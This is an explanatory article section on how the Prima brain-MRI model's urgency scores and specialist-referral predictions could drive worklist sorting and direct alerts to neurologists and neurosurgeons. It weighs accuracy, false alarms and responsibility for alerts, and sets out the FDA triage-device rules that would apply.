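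## How neurologists and neurosurgeons would be brought in

Moving an exam up the worklist brings it to a radiologist sooner, but another doctor usually decides on the treatment. A neurosurgeon decides whether to drain a haematoma, and a stroke neurologist decides whether to give a clot-dissolving drug. For its referral task, Prima predicts which kind of specialist a patient should see. A hospital could combine this prediction with the priority score to contact the right specialist, possibly before a radiologist has looked at the scan.

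### Reordering, alerting and referring

A hospital could act on Prima's output by moving an exam up the worklist, alerting a clinician about a scan that nobody has read, or recommending a referral. Moving the wrong exam up the worklist briefly delays other patients. A wrong alert may wake a surgeon or interrupt an operation. A wrong referral can waste an appointment, but the referring doctor can reject it after reading the report.

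Each action therefore needs its own threshold. If *p* is the probability that the patient needs the action, *B* the benefit if they do and *C* the cost if they don't, the action is worthwhile when

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If reading an urgent exam early does 50 times as much good as reading a non-urgent one early does harm, the hospital should move up every exam with more than a 2% chance of being urgent. If a justified call to a surgeon does four times as much good as a needless one does harm, the hospital should call when the call has more than a 20% chance of being justified.

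The benefit of an alert also depends on how soon the radiologist would have called without it. In the earlier example with one radiologist, a flagged exam waited 20 minutes and took another 20 to read, so an alert at the end of the scan would reach the surgeon about 40 minutes sooner. If nobody reads MRIs until the next morning, the alert could save many hours.

### How Prima recommends a specialist

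Lyu and colleagues trained a separate classifier for referrals on the encoder's 10,240 numbers. It has an output for each of these subspecialties:

| Department | Subspecialties |
|---|---|
| Neurology | General, paediatric, epilepsy, neurocritical care, neuroimmunology, cognitive, oncology, traumatic brain injury, stroke |
| Neurosurgery | General, paediatric, skull base, trauma, tumour, vascular |

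The classifier answers a yes-or-no question for each one. A raw output *z* corresponds to a probability of

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*))

For example, raw outputs of 2.2 for trauma neurosurgery, 0.4 for neurocritical care and −3 for neuroimmunology give probabilities of 90%, 60% and 5%. The probabilities don't have to add up to 100%, because a patient may need a surgeon and an intensive care specialist at the same time.

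The reference answers come from the same table as the urgency levels. The table links each diagnosis to the specialists who treat it. This works well when the images largely determine who should treat the patient, as with a tumour at the base of the skull, but less well for epilepsy, which doctors diagnose mainly from seizures. A scan may show a cause of epilepsy, such as heterotopia, in which nerve cells have settled in the wrong part of the brain. But many people with epilepsy have a normal MRI, so their scans show no diagnosis that the table could link to a specialist.

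A table based only on diagnoses also can't account for whether the patient already has a specialist. Someone who comes for a yearly scan after brain surgery may get a recommendation to see a neurosurgeon, even though their neurosurgeon requested the scan.

### How accurate the recommendations were

Lyu and colleagues report a mean AUROC of 85.1% ± 6.0 points for neurosurgery referrals and 89.1% ± 5.0 points for neurology referrals. The ± values probably describe the spread between subspecialties. If so, the weakest neurosurgery output could have an AUROC below 80%.

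Both means are below the 90.1% that Prima reached for the 52 diagnoses from images alone, even though the diagnoses determine the referrals. One likely reason is that the average over diagnoses gives a rare, easily recognised malformation the same weight as a common finding, while common findings dominate a referral category. The neurosurgery mean may also be lower because surgeons treat several of the diseases that Prima recognises less well, such as malformed blood vessels (mean AUROC 85.3%) and cysts (77.5%).

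Lyu and colleagues don't give the sensitivity of the referral recommendations in the text, but it can be roughly estimated from the AUROC. The estimate assumes bell curves of equal width for the scores of patients who need a given specialist and those who don't. With an AUROC of 85.1%, sensitivity and specificity would both be 77% at the threshold where they are equal. If 5 of 100 patients need a vascular neurosurgeon, the classifier would then recommend one for about 4 of them and for about 22 of the other 95. A lower threshold that caught 95% of the patients who need the surgeon would also flag 57% of those who don't.

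A doctor could still use such a list as a reminder when reading the report, but without the urgency prediction it would be far too inaccurate to trigger telephone calls.

### Combining urgency and referral

The priority score can help decide when to contact a specialist, and the referral prediction which one to contact. A new subdural haematoma and a first diagnosis of multiple sclerosis both require a specialist, but on very different timescales.

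| | New subdural haematoma | First diagnosis of multiple sclerosis |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist | Neurosurgeon | Neuroimmunologist |
| Place in the worklist | Near the front | Usually unchanged |
| Alert before the report | Reasonable if the bleed may be pressing on the brain | Usually unnecessary |
| After the report | Decision on surgery, perhaps within hours | Clinic appointment, usually within weeks |

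The study's table assigns high urgency to the haematoma. The surgeon would want to know which side the blood is on, how thick the layer is and whether the patient is still alert. Prima's diagnosis labels include a shift of the brain to one side, but not the side or size of the haematoma, so the surgeon would have to look at the images before deciding anything.

In multiple sclerosis, the immune system damages the insulation around nerve fibres, which leaves bright spots on a FLAIR sequence. Lyu and colleagues use a new diagnosis of the disease as their example of a referral to neuroimmunology. In a scan they show from a patient's first episode, the blocks that most influenced Prima's prediction were in the diseased areas. But similar spots can have other causes, so the specialist also needs to know the patient's symptoms and often needs a spinal fluid test. A patient who is rapidly losing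 vision or the use of their legs needs help much sooner, but Prima does not receive information about these symptoms.

Prima also can't distinguish new diagnoses from old ones, so it may give the same recommendation for a patient who has had multiple sclerosis for ten years as for one who has just developed it. A hospital could avoid many of these mistakes by checking the patient's record before sending anything. For example, if the neurosurgery department has already seen a patient for the same haematoma, the software could leave the new scan to the radiologist.

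An alert reaches the right person only if Prima predicts both the urgency and the specialist correctly for the same exam, and the study reports these results only separately. Suppose Prima rates 80% of the urgent exams as high and picks the right specialist for 80% of them. The share with both right could be from 60% to 80%, depending on how many of the mistakes fall on the same exams. The hospital would also need a fallback for urgent exams with no clear specialist, such as a message to the doctor who requested the scan.

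### Alerts in the announcement and in the study

In the university's announcement, Fromson reports that Hollon said Prima can automatically alert providers. Fromson adds that the researchers designed the model to recommend whom to alert, and that feedback is available as soon as the scan is over.

Lyu and colleagues did not choose a threshold for alerts, send any alerts or measure how quickly doctors responded. Prima only produces scores, so a hospital would need other software to fetch each finished exam, apply a threshold, look up who is on call and send the alert.

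Such a system is clearly feasible, since hospitals already use similar ones for CT, so the announcement reasonably describes what Prima could be used for. But a reader may think the team had already tried it. Fromson does mention that the research is at an initial stage of evaluation.

The claim has since spread to the doctors who might receive such messages. *Artificial Intelligence and the Evolution of Magnetic Resonance Imaging Interpretation*, a 2026 article in the Neurocritical Care Society's Currents, describes Prima as able to notify the physician automatically. The article's only reference is the journal paper.

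The Michigan team could test the idea without sending any alerts. For each urgent exam, they could record when an alert would have gone out and when a specialist actually learned of the finding. The difference would be the most time an alert could have saved.

### The case for direct alerts

The main argument for direct alerts is that treatment for a stroke or haemorrhage often depends on a specialist outside the radiology department. Normally, a radiologist reads the scan and contacts the referring doctor, who then calls the specialist. A direct alert skips these steps. According to Currents, this is most useful at night and in hospitals with few radiologists, where the wait for a report may be longest.

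The best evidence comes from CT software that looks for a blocked large artery. In the study described earlier, doctors began removing the clot 23 minutes sooner. Thompson and colleagues used an estimate that 3.9% of patients have less disability for every 15 minutes saved. At that rate, about 6 in 100 patients would have less disability. The combined results for one such product also suggest a benefit but are too uncertain to confirm it.

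The evidence for haemorrhage is weaker. Singapore General Hospital texts the treating doctor as well as the neuroradiologist, but it measured the time to the report, not to treatment, so the result doesn't show whether texting the treating doctor made a difference.

These tools also have a simpler task than Prima would. A blocked artery on CT goes to one team that already has a treatment ready, while an urgent brain MRI could need any of several teams. Like a priority score, an alert would help most when the finding is unexpected, as with the outpatient who goes home with a slow bleed. Someone would then also have to contact the patient, and the specialist on call may not have the patient's phone number.

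### The case against direct alerts

False alarms matter more for alerts than for sorting because alerts interrupt people. If every flag in the one-week test of NeuroVFM had gone straight to a specialist, about seven calls a day would have been unnecessary. A few on-call specialists would have received most of these calls, some of them at night.

A hospital could have someone check each flag before forwarding it. The doctors who reviewed NeuroVFM's flags rejected most of the false alarms and none of the urgent cases. This is good evidence for a quick human check, but those doctors had a written list of findings. Prima doesn't produce one, so a radiologist would have to open the scan. If a radiologist is available to do that immediately, moving the exam to the front of the worklist achieves nearly the same thing.

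A specialist might also act on a scan that no radiologist has read. An abscess can look like a malignant tumour, and the two need different treatment. Even detailed software output can be dangerously wrong. Kondepudi and colleagues had an expert check lists of findings from NeuroVFM and GPT-5 for errors about which side of the brain was affected. NeuroVFM made far fewer of these errors, but a surgeon could not rely on either model without looking at the scan.

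Supporters can answer that an alert only prompts the specialist to look at the scan. Neurosurgeons and stroke neurologists routinely read brain scans themselves, and the radiologist still reports the exam afterward. This is a good answer for an obvious haemorrhage, but less so for a subtle infection. It also doesn't address the opposite risk, that doctors who come to expect an alert for every emergency may be reassured when there is no alert and be slower to check the scan of a patient whose emergency the software missed.

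Establishing who is responsible for acting on an alert is the hardest problem to solve with better software. When a radiologist calls the referring doctor about a haemorrhage, both know who has the information. An automatic message might go to a surgeon who has never met the patient, before the radiologist has opened the exam and without the referring doctor knowing about it. The surgeon may assume the radiologist will follow up, while the radiologist may see that an alert went out and assume the surgeon is dealing with it.

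A hospital can assign these duties in advance. For example, it could require the neurosurgeon on call to acknowledge an alert within ten minutes. If there was no reply, the alert would go to a second person. The referring doctor would always get a copy. The tests of Prima and NeuroVFM can't show whether busy staff would follow these rules.

### US rules for triage software

In the United States, triage software of this kind is a medical device, and its maker needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it. The FDA created a category for such software in February 2018, at a manufacturer's request, and added it to the federal regulations in a final order (FDA, 2020) as 21 CFR 892.2080, "radiological computer aided triage and notification software". The category is in class II, the middle of three risk classes, for which the FDA sets special requirements.

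Under the definition reproduced by Innolitics, the software analyses images and notifies "a designated list of clinicians" that time-sensitive images are ready for review. The definition does not restrict the list to radiologists, so it appears to allow a direct alert to a neurosurgeon. The software is not allowed to mark or highlight a location in the original image or remove exams from the reading queue. It works alongside the standard of care, which remains the default for every patient. According to the FDA product page, the software provides no information from its analysis other than triage and notification.

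Applied to Prima, these limits would probably work out as follows:

| Use | Within the triage category? |
|---|---|
| Sorting the worklist by priority score | Yes, if every exam stays in the queue |
| Asking a neurosurgeon to look at a new scan | Yes, if a radiologist still reads it as usual |
| Recommending a clinic appointment for multiple sclerosis | Doubtful, because it goes beyond notification about urgent images |
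| Showing the likely diagnosis or highlighting the suspicious area | No |
| Leaving exams with low scores unread | No |

The eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, lists detection and diagnosis software in a separate category, 892.2090. A company selling all of Prima's functions together would therefore probably need more than the triage category.

The ban on other information affects Prima more than it affects a tool for one disease. FDA (2020) placed CuraCloud's CuraRad-ICH in the triage category. Doctors can tell the finding from that product's name, since ICH is the usual abbreviation for intracranial haemorrhage. An alert from Prima could not name the finding that caused it, so the doctor could only guess it from which team received the message, such as the stroke team.

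Companies usually enter the category through a procedure called 510(k), in which they show that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This can be quick, as when the FDA answered the Dutch company Nico.Lab 29 days after receiving its submission for HALO (FDA, 2021). Prima might take longer because a model that ranks dozens of diseases on MRI is harder to match with an existing product than a tool for a single emergency.

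The manufacturer must also submit test results. The requirements, as reproduced in FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software*, cover the test methods and data, the algorithm's accuracy, the statistical uncertainty and how effective the triage is. Effective triage might, for example, shorten the time until the designated clinicians review the prioritised images. The manufacturer must also break the results down by factors that could affect them, such as lesion type, disease stage and imaging equipment.

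The Prima study meets part of this. It has a large test set, confidence intervals and a comparison of diagnostic accuracy across scanner manufacturers. It doesn't measure the time until review or break down the urgency results by lesion or stage. The breakdown by stage may be the hardest to add, because a company would need new reference answers from doctors for at least part of the test set.

### Prima's current status

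Lyu and colleagues released Prima's parameters, the numbers that training produced, for investigational use only. They don't report any FDA authorisation, and neither they nor Fromson mentions an application. Kondepudi and colleagues state explicitly that the FDA has not approved NeuroVFM and that it should serve only as a research tool.

The model and its code have an MIT licence, an open-source licence that lets people copy, change and sell software. The licence covers copyright, but it doesn't determine whether a hospital may use Prima to manage patients. Other hospitals can run Prima on their own stored exams, if they have approval for research on patient data, and check whether its scores and referrals remain accurate outside Michigan. A study in which Prima's alerts influenced care would need approval from an ethics board and possibly from the FDA.
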